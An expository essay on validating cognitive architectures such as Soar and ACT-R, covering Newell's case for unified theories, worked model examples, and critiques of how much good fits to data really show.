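# What unified cognitive architectures teach about validating mechanistic models of minds

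## Cognitive architectures and what it takes to test one

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed mechanisms a mind uses for every task, written as a computer program. Researchers give the program the knowledge needed for a task, such as solving an equation or flying an aircraft in a simulator. They then run it and compare its output with how long people take, which mistakes they make, how they improve with practice and, more recently, which parts of their brains become active. The two oldest and most widely used architectures are Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, and ACT-R (short for "adaptive control of thought–rational"), which the psychologist John Anderson and his group developed at Carnegie Mellon University.

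A program that takes as long as a person to solve an equation, and makes errors in the same places, may work the way the person does, or it may produce the same times and errors by a quite different process. Validation means telling these two cases apart, which is much harder than getting the program to match the data.

### Newell's complaint

The argument for building cognitive architectures began as a complaint about experimental psychology. Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made it in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972; later authors usually date it to 1973), a commentary on a set of symposium papers. He praised the papers but questioned what they would add up to. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the way people search a memorised list to the moon illusion, including only those for which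 he knew of at least one follow-up study. He also listed 24 either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, and one memory store or two. Thirty more years of the same work would add perhaps a hundred phenomena and forty oppositions, and Newell could not see how they would lead to a science of the mind.

Newell's example was a listening effect: people who hear one series of items in the left ear and another in the right at the same time find it easier to report one whole series and then the other than to report the items in left-right pairs. An early explanation was that switching between ears takes time. Hundreds of papers followed. While Newell was preparing his comments, a new issue of *Science* arrived with another explanation, based on how long each item has to survive in memory, and he was confident that it would not settle anything.

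Newell's diagnosis was that people can do the same task by many different methods, depending on their goals, their knowledge and small details of the set-up. If an experimenter doesn't know which method people used, someone can always explain the results by proposing another one. Averaging makes this worse. If every learner in a group jumps from ignorance to mastery in a single trial, but on different trials, the group's average is a smooth curve that describes none of them. Newell thought psychologists had left out the control structure, the part of a system that determines which elementary operation comes next. He pointed to Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's influential model of memory, which specifies the memory stores precisely but lets the control processes be whatever each new task requires, so a theorist can always construct another account.

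Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that perform the experimental task, which the usual flow diagrams cannot do. They could study all of one complex task, such as chess. Or they could keep their many small experiments and build a single program that reads the instructions for each one and carries it out. Cognitive architectures grew from this last idea, which is attractive because a mechanism adjusted to fit one experiment must still work in all the others.

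He acknowledged that this would be hard. He compared finding the mind's control system to working out a computer's machine language from the outputs of running programs, without seeing any code. He still thought it possible, because each candidate system has its own profile of processing times and memory loads, and a large and varied enough set of tasks should expose the differences. This was more a hope than something he had demonstrated. In later terms, it is a claim about identifiability, meaning whether the available data could single out one mechanism among its rivals.

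### The architecture and the task model

The word "architecture" comes from computing. A computer has a processor, a memory and a fixed cycle for fetching and executing instructions, but nearly everything its user sees depends on the program it is running. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) applied this distinction to people. A person's behaviour depends on the architecture, but also on the person's goal, situation and knowledge. If the architecture worked perfectly, anyone who knew those three things could predict the behaviour without knowing the architecture. Its effects become visible where performance falls short of knowledge, in slowness, forgetting and slips, which is why so much of the evidence about architectures consists of response times and errors. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird also warned that an architecture's effects are hard to see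 because the programs it executes obscure them.

An architecture produces no behaviour until a modeller adds the knowledge for a particular task, usually as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the system's current state. The architecture and the added knowledge together make a task model, and only task models are tested against data.

Taatgen and Anderson, in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures*, give an example in which the architecture and the task knowledge are easy to tell apart. TacAir-Soar is a simulated fighter pilot built on the Soar architecture. Its task knowledge is more than 8,000 production rules, which the developers drew from expert pilots, standard doctrine and tactics. In one large military exercise, TacAir-Soar models flew about 100 of the aircraft among 3,700 computer-controlled vehicles, and observers considered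 their behaviour human-like. TacAir-Soar was an engineering success, but Taatgen and Anderson acknowledge that it is much weaker as evidence about the human mind. Its success may be due to Soar or to clever modellers with good experts to consult, and a completely different program might have produced an equally believable pilot. Human pilots also have to learn what they know, whereas the developers wrote TacAir-Soar's rules by hand and left Soar's learning mechanism unused.

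### ACT-R on one equation

ACT-R consists of modules, which are specialised processors for functions such as vision, hand movements and memory for facts. Each module has a buffer, a small store that holds one item at a time. A module can process many things at once, as when the visual module processes the whole visual field or the memory module searches many facts in parallel, but the rest of the system can access only the one object or fact in the buffer. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) compares this with ordinary awareness, in which people are aware of the fact they have just recalled but not of everything stored in long-term memory.

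Production rules coordinate the modules. On each cycle, ACT-R compares its rules with the contents of the buffers, selects one that matches, and carries out its action, which changes a buffer or sends a module a request. The theory assumes that a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, a figure that several other architectures, including Soar, also adopted. When more than one rule matches, ACT-R chooses the one with the highest utility, which is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, times the value of the goal, minus the expected effort, usually measured in time. Random noise alters the utilities, so ACT-R sometimes selects the second-best rule, and experience adjusts the estimates of both probability and effort.

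*A central circuit of the mind* (Anderson, Fincham and colleagues, 2008) traces how a model solves the equation 7x + 3 = 38. The model uses an unwinding strategy, stripping away the operations around x one by one. The visual module encodes a fragment of the equation, "+ 3", and puts it in its buffer. A rule matches and selects a step. The goal module, which tracks what the system is trying to do, now holds the aim of removing the + 3. The memory module receives the cue 8 − 3 and returns the answer, 5. The imaginal module, which holds representations of things not in view, changes its version of the problem from 7x = 38 − 3 to 7x = 35. The model then repeats much the same steps (picking a rule, adjusting the goal, retrieving and rewriting) to remove the 7, and the manual module programs the press of the "5" key.

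Each rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire, and the retrievals, the rewriting and the keypress take additional time. Modules can work in parallel, but a rule that needs a retrieved number cannot fire until the retrieval finishes, so many of these durations add up. The total is the model's predicted response time.

But a traditional experiment records only that total and the answer. The trace contains about a dozen internal events, and a different sequence with the same total would pass the same test. Anderson and Fincham's group acknowledge that keystrokes and eye movements had not tested their detailed assumptions about which modules were active. This is one reason they turned to brain imaging.

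### Retrieving a fact, with numbers

ACT-R's best-known equations govern how long the memory module takes. Every stored fact has an activation, and part of it, the base level B, depends on when the person last used the fact and how often:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here each t is the time since one past use, and d is the rate of decay, which ACT-R modellers set to 0.5 by default. Each use adds to the sum, and its contribution fades over time. The form of the equation came from Anderson and Lael Schooler's study of how the pattern of an item's past occurrences predicts whether it will come up again, not from fitting memory experiments. B follows the logarithm of the odds that the item will come up again.

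Suppose someone has used the fact 35 ÷ 7 = 5 three times, 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. With d = 0.5, the three terms are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so B = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22.

The current context adds to this. Each relevant item in view, here 35 and 7, passes some activation to the fact, and passes less if it also belongs to many other facts. ACT-R writes the strength of each link as S − ln(fan), where the fan is the number of facts connected to the item, and divides attention equally among the items. With S = 2, a typical estimate, and a fan of 2 for both numbers, the context contributes 2 − ln 2 = 1.31. The total activation A is then 1.08. The retrieval time is

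T = F·e⁻ᴬ

where F, the latency factor, converts activation into seconds. Since e⁻¹·⁰⁸ is about 0.34, the prediction is about 0.34 times F. If F is 0.35 seconds, the retrieval takes 118 milliseconds. If F is 0.89 seconds, it takes 301.

Both values of F are acceptable. The decay rate hardly varies from one ACT-R model to the next, but Anderson and Bothell's group report that F has varied substantially. F is a free parameter, which modellers set by fitting it to data. Changing it does not change the ratio between two retrieval times. If the person uses the fact once more, one second before the request, the sum rises from 0.8 to 1.8. The predicted time then falls by 66 milliseconds to 53 with the small F, or by 167 milliseconds to 134 with the large one. A modeller can therefore get a bigger practice effect by choosing a larger F, but the new time is 44 per cent of the old with either value.

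A fit to real data shows the same split between what the theory supplies and what the modellers estimate. Peter Pirolli and Anderson had people practise recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Each person and place appeared in either one sentence or three. Recognition got faster with practice but stayed slower for people and places that appeared in three. To fit the times, Anderson and Bothell's group took the decay rate, link strengths and attention weights from earlier work. They estimated only F, at 890 milliseconds, and a constant of 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and pressing a key. The predictions correlated with the data at 0.986. As the group point out, the correlation would be the same for any other values of the two estimates, since they only stretch and shift the predicted curve. The correlation therefore tests the curve's shape, which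 the theory supplied, but not the absolute times. Even the shape depended partly on this kind of data, because the link strengths came from an earlier fit to experiments of the same type.

Parameters can also constrain one another, if modellers respect the relations between them. In ACT-R, retrieval fails when a fact's activation is below a threshold τ, and across many fitted models τ and the latency factor F have tended to obey F = 0.35e^τ. If the relation holds in the example above, raising F from 0.35 to 0.89 raises the threshold from 0 to 0.93. With the usual noise setting, the chance of retrieving the fact before the extra rehearsal then drops from 94 per cent to 59 per cent. A modeller who has to fit errors as well as times therefore can't adjust F freely. The relation is only a regularity among past fits, though, and the architecture doesn't enforce it.

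There is some dispute about what F measures. *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* (van der Velde et al., 2022) matched ACT-R's retrieval process to a standard model of speeded decisions and interpreted F as response caution. This interpretation gives F a psychological meaning and gives modellers a reason to let it differ between people and occasions.

### Soar's cycle

Soar treats a task as a problem space, which consists of possible states and operators that turn one state into another. In algebra, the states are equations, and "subtract 3 from both sides" is an operator. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a cycle that starts with input from perception. Rules then fire in parallel to describe the situation, propose operators and supply preferences among them. When no more rules apply, a fixed procedure selects one operator, further rules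 carry it out, and any commands go to the motor system. A Soar rule therefore has a smaller role than an ACT-R rule, because it only contributes knowledge to a decision, whereas ACT-R makes each decision by choosing a rule.

Soar's most distinctive feature is how it handles an impasse, a point where its knowledge doesn't determine what to do next. Suppose that rules propose two operators for 7x + 3 = 38, subtracting 3 and dividing by 7, and no rule favours either. Soar creates a substate, a separate working area for resolving the tie, and runs the same cycle of proposing, selecting and applying operators there. It might simulate each operator, find that subtraction gives 7x = 35 and division gives fractions, and return a preference for subtraction. Chunking, Soar's original learning mechanism, then traces back through the reasoning to find which features of the original situation the result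 depended on, and makes them the conditions of a new rule. The rule fires on the next equation of this kind and prevents the impasse, so practice makes Soar faster by replacing deliberation with recognition.

In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) finds that the two architectures share the same overall arrangement of memories and that both perform one deliberate act about every 50 milliseconds when they model people. Their working memories differ in a way that matters a good deal for testing. ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers that each hold a single item, while Soar's has no size limit. Laird acknowledges that having no limit makes complex agents easier to build but makes human limits on short-term memory less likely to appear in a model. An architecture that doesn't restrict how much a task model can hold in working memory cannot explain why people lose track of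 things.

### Where the modeller has freedom

A task model that fails to match the data can be wrong in any of several places, and the modeler can adjust any of them. Four kinds of adjustment recur throughout the history of cognitive architectures.

Parameters are the most visible thing a modeller can adjust. Some, like the decay rate, have settled at conventional values, but others, like F, get a new value in most models. Newell had already praised a way to constrain them that few modellers have taken the trouble to use. For a thesis on mental multiplication, Donald Dansereau built a model with half a dozen or more parameters and measured each one in small separate experiments, so he had nothing left to adjust when he compared the model with the multiplication times.

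Modellers have more freedom in choosing task knowledge than in setting parameters, because there is almost no limit on the rules and strategies they may write in. Taatgen and Anderson discuss two models of the Sugar Factory task, in which people decide each day how many workers to assign to a factory to reach a production target. A model by Dieter Wallach and Christian Lebiere has just two rules, one that guesses and one that tries to recall a similar past case, and it improves as cases accumulate. A model by Danilo Fum and Andrea Stocco has five competing strategies and improves by learning which of them work. The two models give different accounts of what people learn. Taatgen and Anderson prefer the two-rule model for its simplicity, but add in a footnote that Fum and Stocco had produced new data that their own model fitted and the simpler one did not. According to the same footnote, a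 modified version of the simpler model then fitted the new data too, so neither simplicity nor the extra experiment settled which account was right.

The architecture itself can change. Early ACT-R had a goal stack, a perfect memory for unfinished goals that returned the system to the right one whenever it completed a subgoal. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton showed that people's errors in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves discs between pegs, depend on how long ago they last attended to a goal. A perfect stack cannot produce that pattern, but a model that kept its goals in ordinary, fallible memory predicted the error rates well. Eye-movement data from Anderson and Scott Douglass then suggested that people often rebuild a forgotten goal by looking at the puzzle again, and later versions of ACT-R dropped the stack. The change was surely a response to evidence, but the theory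 kept its name, so a record of successes under one name may belong to several different sets of mechanisms. Modellers also make smaller additions for particular tasks. Laird notes that many ACT-R models include extra modules and buffers, such as stores for the intermediate results of language processing, and these make it harder to separate the fixed architecture from the added knowledge.

Bridging assumptions link part of a model to something researchers measure. The 597 milliseconds allowed for reading and responding in the sentence experiment is a modest one. Brain imaging requires bolder assumptions about which region corresponds to which module, and these can change. Anderson's group tied the goal module mainly to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in 2004 and to the anterior cingulate cortex in 2008. When a prediction based on such a link fails, the module or the link may be wrong,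 and the modeller cannot tell which from the failure alone.

These freedoms are legitimate, since every science adjusts its parameters and revises its theories. But they mean that a good match between model and data is weak evidence until we know how many other results the same theory, with the same room for adjustment, could have matched.

### The same question about neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A large language model contains billions of numbers set by training, and nobody wrote the procedure it uses to add two figures or complete a rhyme. Researchers try to recover such procedures. For instance, they may look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour.

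Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over Newell. He compared his task to inferring a machine language without ever seeing the code, while they can read every number in the network, change any of them and run the network again. But a complete list of the numbers explains very little. To explain the network, researchers need a simpler description of it, and producing one involves choices an ACT-R modeller would recognise: which parts to leave out, how closely the description has to reproduce the network's output, and what a given pattern of internal activity stands for, which is in effect a bridging assumption.

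Researchers have asked for decades when a cognitive architecture that reproduces behaviour is the right account of the mechanism behind it, and the same question arises here. A network that adds two-digit numbers correctly might add column by column and carry, as children learn to do, or it might look up each answer in a large stored table. Both descriptions reproduce every answer on a test of two-digit sums. To distinguish them, someone has to try longer numbers, or disable the part that supposedly does the carrying and see which answers go wrong.

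## Soar and Newell's case for a single theory of cognition

Newell returned to his complaint of fifteen years earlier in the William James Lectures, which he gave at Harvard in spring 1987 and published in 1990 as *Unified Theories of Cognition*. He argued that psychologists should build theories in which a single set of mechanisms accounts for perception, thought and action. This time he had a candidate, Soar, which he used as his worked example.

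### The argument

Newell began from psychology's success in finding many regularities that hold for almost everyone. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) gives several examples. Fitts's law uses a target's distance and size to predict how long a person takes to move a pointer to it. When people decide whether an item was on a list they have memorised, their response time rises linearly with the length of the list. People who learn an ordered list by repetition learn its two ends before its middle. Each finding has its own theories, which Newell called microtheories because their authors had not had to make them fit with anyone else's.

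But one mind produces all of these results. The mechanisms of list memory may differ from those of pointing, yet they must be able to work together, and nobody can tell whether separate microtheories meet this condition until someone tries to combine them. Lehman and colleagues compare the situation to a jigsaw in which each discipline has cut up its own part of the picture, sometimes overlapping with a neighbour's, with no guarantee that the pieces fit. Newell's answer was to start building a single theory of the whole mind.

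A single architecture constrains modellers more than separate theories do. Suppose, for illustration, that ten theories of ten tasks have three adjustable numbers each, or thirty in total. One architecture with five shared numbers and one extra number per task has only fifteen. Once modellers have set the shared numbers using the first few tasks, changing one to fit the tenth may worsen the fit to the other nine. But if every task also needs its own rules and strategies, this advantage can easily disappear.

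Soar's timing assumptions, for example, carry over to its model of reading. According to *Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (Lewis, Huffman and colleagues, 1990), Soar modellers at the time assumed that retrieving knowledge from long-term memory took on the order of 10 milliseconds, and that a decision cycle, in which Soar selects its next step, took on the order of 100. People read 200 to 300 words a minute, which leaves 200 to 300 milliseconds per word, or two or three decision cycles. Soar therefore has no time to work out the grammar of a sentence step by step. NL-Soar, the group's language system, had to understand each word with a single operator, using rules that chunking had stored during earlier, slower attempts at similar sentences. In a preliminary analysis of a few test sentences, about half of these rules applied only to particular words, and the rest were also fairly specific.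 If the model is right, fluent readers depend on a very large number of narrow rules.

A modeller who studied reading alone could have picked whatever cycle time made the model work. Soar's constraint on cycle time is loose, though, because the times are specified only to an order of magnitude. A cycle of 30 milliseconds would give Soar seven to ten steps per word and much more room for deliberation.

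Newell thought the argument could succeed even if Soar was not the right theory. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) presents Soar as an exemplar, meant to show that unified theories are feasible, and calls for several competing attempts. In the book, Newell applies Soar to typing, memorised lists, arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits, children's understanding of a balance beam, and stimulus-response compatibility (people respond faster when, say, the left-hand button goes with the left-hand light). Newell acknowledged that these treatments vary in depth and adequacy. They also vary in how much of their evidence came from running Soar.

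### Syllogisms

In *Modeling Human Syllogistic Reasoning in Soar* (1988), Polk and Newell had Soar itself solve syllogisms and compared its answers with those of 20 students at the University of Milan, whom Philip Johnson-Laird and Bruno Bara had tested a few years before. A syllogism gives two premises that share a term and asks what follows about the other two terms. Each premise takes one of four forms ("all", "some", "no" or "some … are not"), and the terms can appear in four arrangements, which makes 64 syllogisms. The students had unlimited time, but only 38 per cent of their answers were correct, and there were seven problems that nobody solved. A good theory therefore has to reproduce people's errors as well as their correct answers.

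One syllogism has the premises "Some archers are not bowlers" and "All canoeists are bowlers". The program reads both and builds a simple representation of the situation. To form a conclusion, it takes "archers" from the first premise as the subject and looks for a predicate, but its representation is incomplete and it reaches an impasse. Neither premise helps as it stands, so the program reverses the second one to get "All bowlers are canoeists", which doesn't follow. Adding this gives it the predicate "are canoeists". It then copies "some" from the first premise and answers "Some archers are canoeists". Eight of the 20 students gave the same wrong answer, and seven gave the correct one, "Some archers are not canoeists".

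Soar supplied the general machinery of operators, impasses and the resulting subgoals. Polk and Newell added six problem spaces and their operators for this task. They also adopted Johnson-Laird's assumption that people reason by building models of the situations that premises describe.

One program gives only one answer per syllogism, but the students disagreed with one another, so Polk and Newell made 12 variants by combining three choices: whether the program creates extra premises like the reversed one, how it records that something lacks a property, and whether a premise about some archers adds to what it has recorded about archers. They then chose how many students each variant should represent to make the totals fit the data as closely as possible. Together the variants cover 980 of the 1,154 answers that took a permitted form, or 85 per cent, and the predicted and observed frequencies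 correlate at 0.87.

The coverage is more impressive than the correlation, which depends on up to a dozen frequencies that Polk and Newell set to fit the same data. There are 576 possible pairings of a syllogism with a permitted answer, and the students' answers fell in 193 of them. The variants produce 132 pairings, and students gave all but one of them. A random selection of 132 pairings would include about 44 that students gave. The theory therefore rules out most of the pairings, and Polk and Newell point out that rival theories predicted many answers that nobody gave.

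They then tried a second group of 20 people, who had got 58 per cent right. To cover this group they doubled the family to 24 variants, which accounted for 87 per cent of the answers but also produced 11 that nobody gave. A larger scheme has ten parameters, each with its settings ranked from less to more logically valid. If the scheme describes real differences between reasoners, the more accurate group should need more valid settings. The most common variant in the new group had more valid settings on three parameters and the same settings on the other seven. This result could have gone the other way, so it is a fairer test than the fit to the first group.

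It is hard to say how much of this supports Soar. Polk and Newell did not compare response times or report on learning, so the length of the decision cycle and chunking did not contribute to the match. The three choices that separate the variants all concern the program's knowledge and how it interprets premises. A different architecture with the same representation and choices might well have given the same answers. Polk and Newell defend their use of Soar by arguing that it made their problem spaces less arbitrary. For instance, the problem space for understanding premises was also supposed to be part of a general theory of language comprehension.

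### A practice curve from before Soar

People get faster at almost any task according to the power law of practice, T = BN⁻ᵃ, where T is the time a trial takes, N is the number of trials so far, B is the time for the first trial, and a determines how quickly the person improves. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion, so people keep improving, but more and more slowly. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) proposed in *Learning by Chunking* that this pattern is caused by chunking, the mechanism that Soar also uses to learn.

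Rosenbloom and Newell took their data from an experiment by Robert Seibel. A person faces ten lights, some of them on, and must press the buttons under the lit ones. There are 1,023 possible patterns, and Seibel's practice curve covers more than 75,000 trials. Rosenbloom and Newell's model starts by handling one light at a time. Whenever it handles two patterns in succession, it stores the pair as a chunk, which it can later handle in one step.

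The structure of the task then explains why improvement slows. A particular setting of two lights comes up about once in four trials, a setting of five lights about once in 32, and a full pattern of ten once in 1,023. Small chunks are therefore quick to learn and immediately useful, while large ones take many trials to learn and are seldom useful afterwards.

Soar did not produce the curve. Rosenbloom and Newell wrote their model in an earlier production system called Xaps2. The model ran successfully for nine trials with five lights and one hand but was too slow to run for longer, so they wrote a second, faster program to calculate which chunks it would have learned. This program estimated each trial's length as 13 cycles plus 31 for every pattern processed, figures they took from the nine trials. A trial with five separate patterns takes 168 cycles, for example, and one with a single chunk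 covering all five takes 44.

A model that learns at every opportunity also masters the whole task too quickly, within three or four thousand trials, whereas people are still improving after tens of thousands. Rosenbloom and Newell fixed this by assuming that the model learns from only one opportunity in a hundred. With that setting, 72,633 simulated trials produced a power-law curve.

Rosenbloom and Newell conclude that the simulated curve belongs to the same family as the human ones, but they measure it in program cycles, not seconds, so the match is only in form. The one-in-a-hundred figure did not come from the theory. The match in form is some evidence for chunking, since the form came from the chunking mechanism and the structure of the task. But other mechanisms could also explain it. Gordon Logan later derived the same law from a theory in which people store every past episode and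 respond with whichever comes to mind first.

The curve is also only indirect evidence for Soar. Xaps2 formed a chunk from any two patterns it handled in a row, whereas Soar forms one when it resolves an impasse, so the older rule's success may not carry over to Soar's.

### What carried over to other tasks

The Soar group reused its assumptions, as Newell's argument requires. In *Toward a Unified Theory of Immediate Reasoning in Soar*, Polk, Newell and Richard Lewis began to extend the syllogism theory to other short reasoning tasks, using a small set of basic problem spaces for all of them. A model by Tony Simon then used the attention operators from this work for puzzles such as A, B, A, C, A, ?, in which people continue a series.

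Lewis and colleagues report that Simon's program solved 10 of the 15 series in a classic set. The five it failed on were among the hardest for people, and the number of decision cycles it needed for the others corresponded closely to how hard people found them. Lewis and colleagues give no figure for this correspondence, and nobody had yet compared the program's learning with human learning. The five unsolved series may be hard for Soar for the same reasons they are hard for people, or Simon may not yet have given it the knowledge to solve them.

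Bonnie John's Browser-Soar is at the other extreme of detail. It reproduces 67 seconds of one programmer's search through an online help system, including three failed attempts to find the right text and two changes of strategy. The model has many details to match in such a record, but a single episode can't show whether it would also fit another user.

Lewis and colleagues argue that combining capabilities in this way adds constraints and leaves theorists with fewer degrees of freedom. That is plausible for the decision cycle, which applies to every task. But the attention operators are knowledge that modellers added to Soar, so their usefulness in two tasks is evidence more for the operators than for the architecture.

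### The 1992 commentaries

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Newell's summary of the book with commentaries from other researchers. Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce called theirs "SOAR as a world view, not a theory". The philosopher Patrick Suppes raised a similar worry in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*. He praised the book's audacity but doubted that there was much content in the claim that people treat every task as a search through a problem space. He compared it to set theory, which is rich enough to describe almost any structure in language or nature. He also imagined a physicist announcing that every physical problem can be stated in terms of particles; this would not advance physics until someone added specific assumptions about the particles and applied them in detail.

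The objection applies to the syllogism result. If any task can be set up as a problem space, then setting up syllogisms that way tests nothing, and the explanation comes from the operators and representations. Newell could answer that Soar has further commitments, such as chunking and the decision cycle, but the syllogism data didn't test those.

Suppes's main complaint was that the theory lacked detail, especially about language. He estimated that more than 10,000 articles contained substantial data on how people acquire and use language, and Newell had not tried to deal with them. Many of the features that Newell listed as common to Soar and human cognition, such as pursuing goals and being distractible, are also found in animals without language. Suppes also objected that Soar had no central place for probability, although people face uncertainty in perceiving, planning, acting and learning.

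The complaint about language is a fair criticism of the book but less fair to the wider project. By 1990 NL-Soar handled about three-quarters of a standard outline of English syntax and could follow simple instructions. This showed that the system worked, but it still had to be compared with human readers.

Newell replied to the commentators in *SOAR as a unified theory of cognition* (1992). He died the same year, and his collaborators Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird continued the reply in *Overview of Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (1993). They thought he had countered some of the criticisms, but still listed them all as challenges. The list has 17 entries, including language, short-term memory, emotion, uncertainty, the treatment of psychological data and the "undetermined character" of psychological theory in Soar. For many entries they cite new work, such as models of pilots and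 studies of sentences that mislead readers. They cite none for uncertainty or for item recognition, the task with memorised lists that was one of the book's demonstrations.

This response fits Newell's view of how a unified theory should develop. He thought such a theory would always have strong areas, a leading edge and unexplored territory, so critics should not reject it because of gaps. In reply to the charge that such a theory cannot be refuted, Newell followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos and argued that researchers should judge it by how it develops over time. But a list of topics still to cover is an odd test of a theory, because a theory flexible enough to model anything would do very well on coverage. Anderson and Christian Lebiere later turned Newell's criteria into a "Newell test" for theories of mind. In *Poppering the Newell test*, Taatgen objected that the test emphasised what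 a theory should cover and did too little to exclude false predictions.

### The precedent of Hull

Psychology had tried grand theories before. The best known was Clark Hull's. Hull, a psychologist at Yale, tried from the 1930s to derive the behaviour of all mammals from formal postulates, working largely from experiments on rats. In his system the tendency to make a response is habit strength multiplied by drive, so a well-trained rat that isn't hungry doesn't respond. When experiments showed that rats change their running speed almost at once after the size of the reward changes, faster than habits could grow or fade, Hull added another factor for incentive. Followers of his rival Edward Tolman explained many of the same experiments quite differently. By the 1960s most psychologists had moved on, though no experiment had settled the matter.

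Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice raised this precedent in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), the most thorough critique of Newell's programme. They concluded that his arguments did not adequately address the problems that had troubled the theories of the 1930s. Soar resembles Hull's theory in uncomfortable ways. It is very broad, its supporters did most of the modelling, and they could add knowledge to a task model as easily as Hull could add a factor to an equation.

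Soar has lasted longer than Hull's system did. In 2022 Laird still described it as an attempt at a unified theory, and Soar's *Publications* page lists new papers for 2026. But longevity is not evidence that a theory is true, particularly when its program is also useful for building robots and simulated pilots.

Soar has one advantage over Hull's theory. Because Soar is a program, anyone can find out what a Soar model implies by running it, without arguing over what follows from the postulates. Cooper and Shallice's other main objection arises from this same advantage.

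### Irrelevant specification

A program has to specify everything, including details the theory doesn't cover. Cooper and Shallice call this the problem of irrelevant specification. For example, the syllogism program looks for the subject of its conclusion before it looks for the predicate. This order may be a claim about how people reason, or it may be there only because the program had to look for one of them first. The answers depend on the whole program, so when they match the students' answers, it is unclear whether the match supports the order of steps, the reversed premises, the idea of problem spaces or some combination of these. A mismatch is just as hard to interpret, because a defender of the theory can always blame a detail that was never part of it.

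Rosenbloom and colleagues began to address the problem by describing Soar at four levels: as an agent with goals and knowledge, as a set of interacting problem spaces, as an architecture, and as a C program running on particular hardware. Nobody reads the C code as a claim about the brain. But most of the doubtful details are in the two middle levels, where a reader can't tell which are assumptions of the theory and which were chosen for convenience.

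The remedy is to separate the theory from its implementation by writing down the psychological claims first, precisely enough to check, and marking everything else in the program as filler. Changing the filler should then not change the predictions. If the syllogism program gave the same answers when it looked for the predicate first, the order would be irrelevant and the match would not support it. If the answers changed, the order would be a hidden part of the theory and would need its own evidence. Polk and Newell's 12 variants come close to this method, but Polk and Newell used the variants to represent differences between people and did not report what happens when other details change.

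Cooper and Shallice thought unified theories were possible but needed rigorous testing and unusual care about method, and they found that Soar fell short. They called it an impressive body of research, but judged it ill specified as a psychological theory and concluded that it did not survive close empirical scrutiny. A theory can be ill specified even when its program specifies too much, because nobody has said which parts of the program are claims of the theory and which the programmer only needed to make it run.

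The Soar group recognised part of this. Under the heading of undetermined theory, Rosenbloom and colleagues list Scott Huffman's work on deriving the constraints that a unified theory places on its task models. Newell's argument depends on such constraints. If Soar's fixed mechanisms rule out some task models that would fit the data, a modeller can't write whatever rules fit the data, and a good fit begins to count as evidence for the architecture.

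## ACT-R and the charge that it can fit anything

Researchers have fitted ACT-R models to data on memory, arithmetic, driving, air-traffic control and how children learn verbs. ACT-R's defenders count these fits as evidence for it. Its critics reply that a fit is not evidence for a theory that could have fitted the opposite results just as well. The dispute depends on how wide a range of results ACT-R could have fitted, which modellers seldom report.

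### What a good fit leaves out

Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that a close fit to data is often mistakenly treated as support for a theory with free parameters. From a good fit alone, readers can't tell which results the theory could not have fitted, how precise the data are, or whether any other result was likely in the first place. Precision matters because noisy data may also be compatible with results that the theory rules out. Roberts and Pashler could find no case in which a theory supported mainly by good fits had led to demonstrable progress.

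Suppose an experiment has 100 plausible outcomes, all equally likely if the theory under test is false. A strict theory allows 10 of them, a flexible theory allows 90, and the result is one that both allow. If the strict theory were false, it would have had a 10 per cent chance of passing, so passing multiplies the odds in its favour by 1/0.1, or 10. For the flexible theory the factor is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who gave each theory an even chance of being true beforehand should now be 91 per cent confident in the strict one and 53 per cent confident in the flexible one. The flexible theory would need 22 independent successes to gain as much support as the strict theory gained from one.

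The strict theory gains less from a match when the measurements are noisy or the result was already expected. If the measurements are so rough that researchers would have reported a match for 50 of the 100 outcomes, the factor falls from 10 to 2, and confidence rises only to 67 per cent. If earlier work had already made it 95 per cent certain that the result would be one of the ten, the factor is 1.05. A theory that predicts that people get faster with practice gains roughly this little, because that result is already expected.

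The experiment with the hippie in the park did constrain ACT-R somewhat, because neither of the two estimated numbers could change the order of the conditions. With its other settings fixed, ACT-R could not have fitted results in which people slowed down with practice, or recognised a person or place faster when it appeared in more sentences. But nobody expected practice to slow people down, and earlier experiments had already shown that extra associations slow recognition. ACT-R's prediction of the exact shape of the improvement over ten days could more easily have been wrong.

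Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied to the critique in 2002 that theory development should begin with good fits, though it should not end with them. This is sensible, since a theory that can't fit the data even after adjustment can reasonably be discarded. Anderson and Lebiere defended ACT-R by arguing that the number and range of results a theory has to fit constrain it more than the closeness of each fit. This is Newell's argument for unified theories, and it depends on the theory staying the same from one experiment to the next. Twenty-two successes are stronger evidence than one only if the modellers don't choose a new set of 90 permitted outcomes each time.

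Statisticians have ways to measure a model's flexibility. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues warn that some statistical models tend to fit many possible patterns of data, so a good fit is more likely to mislead than to inform. Researchers can check for this by giving a model many artificial data sets and counting how many it fits. Another method, model flexibility analysis, runs a model across its parameter settings and records the share of conceivable outcomes it produces. Critics have shown that this method can misjudge two models even when one is a special case of the other. They prefer techniques such as cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest.

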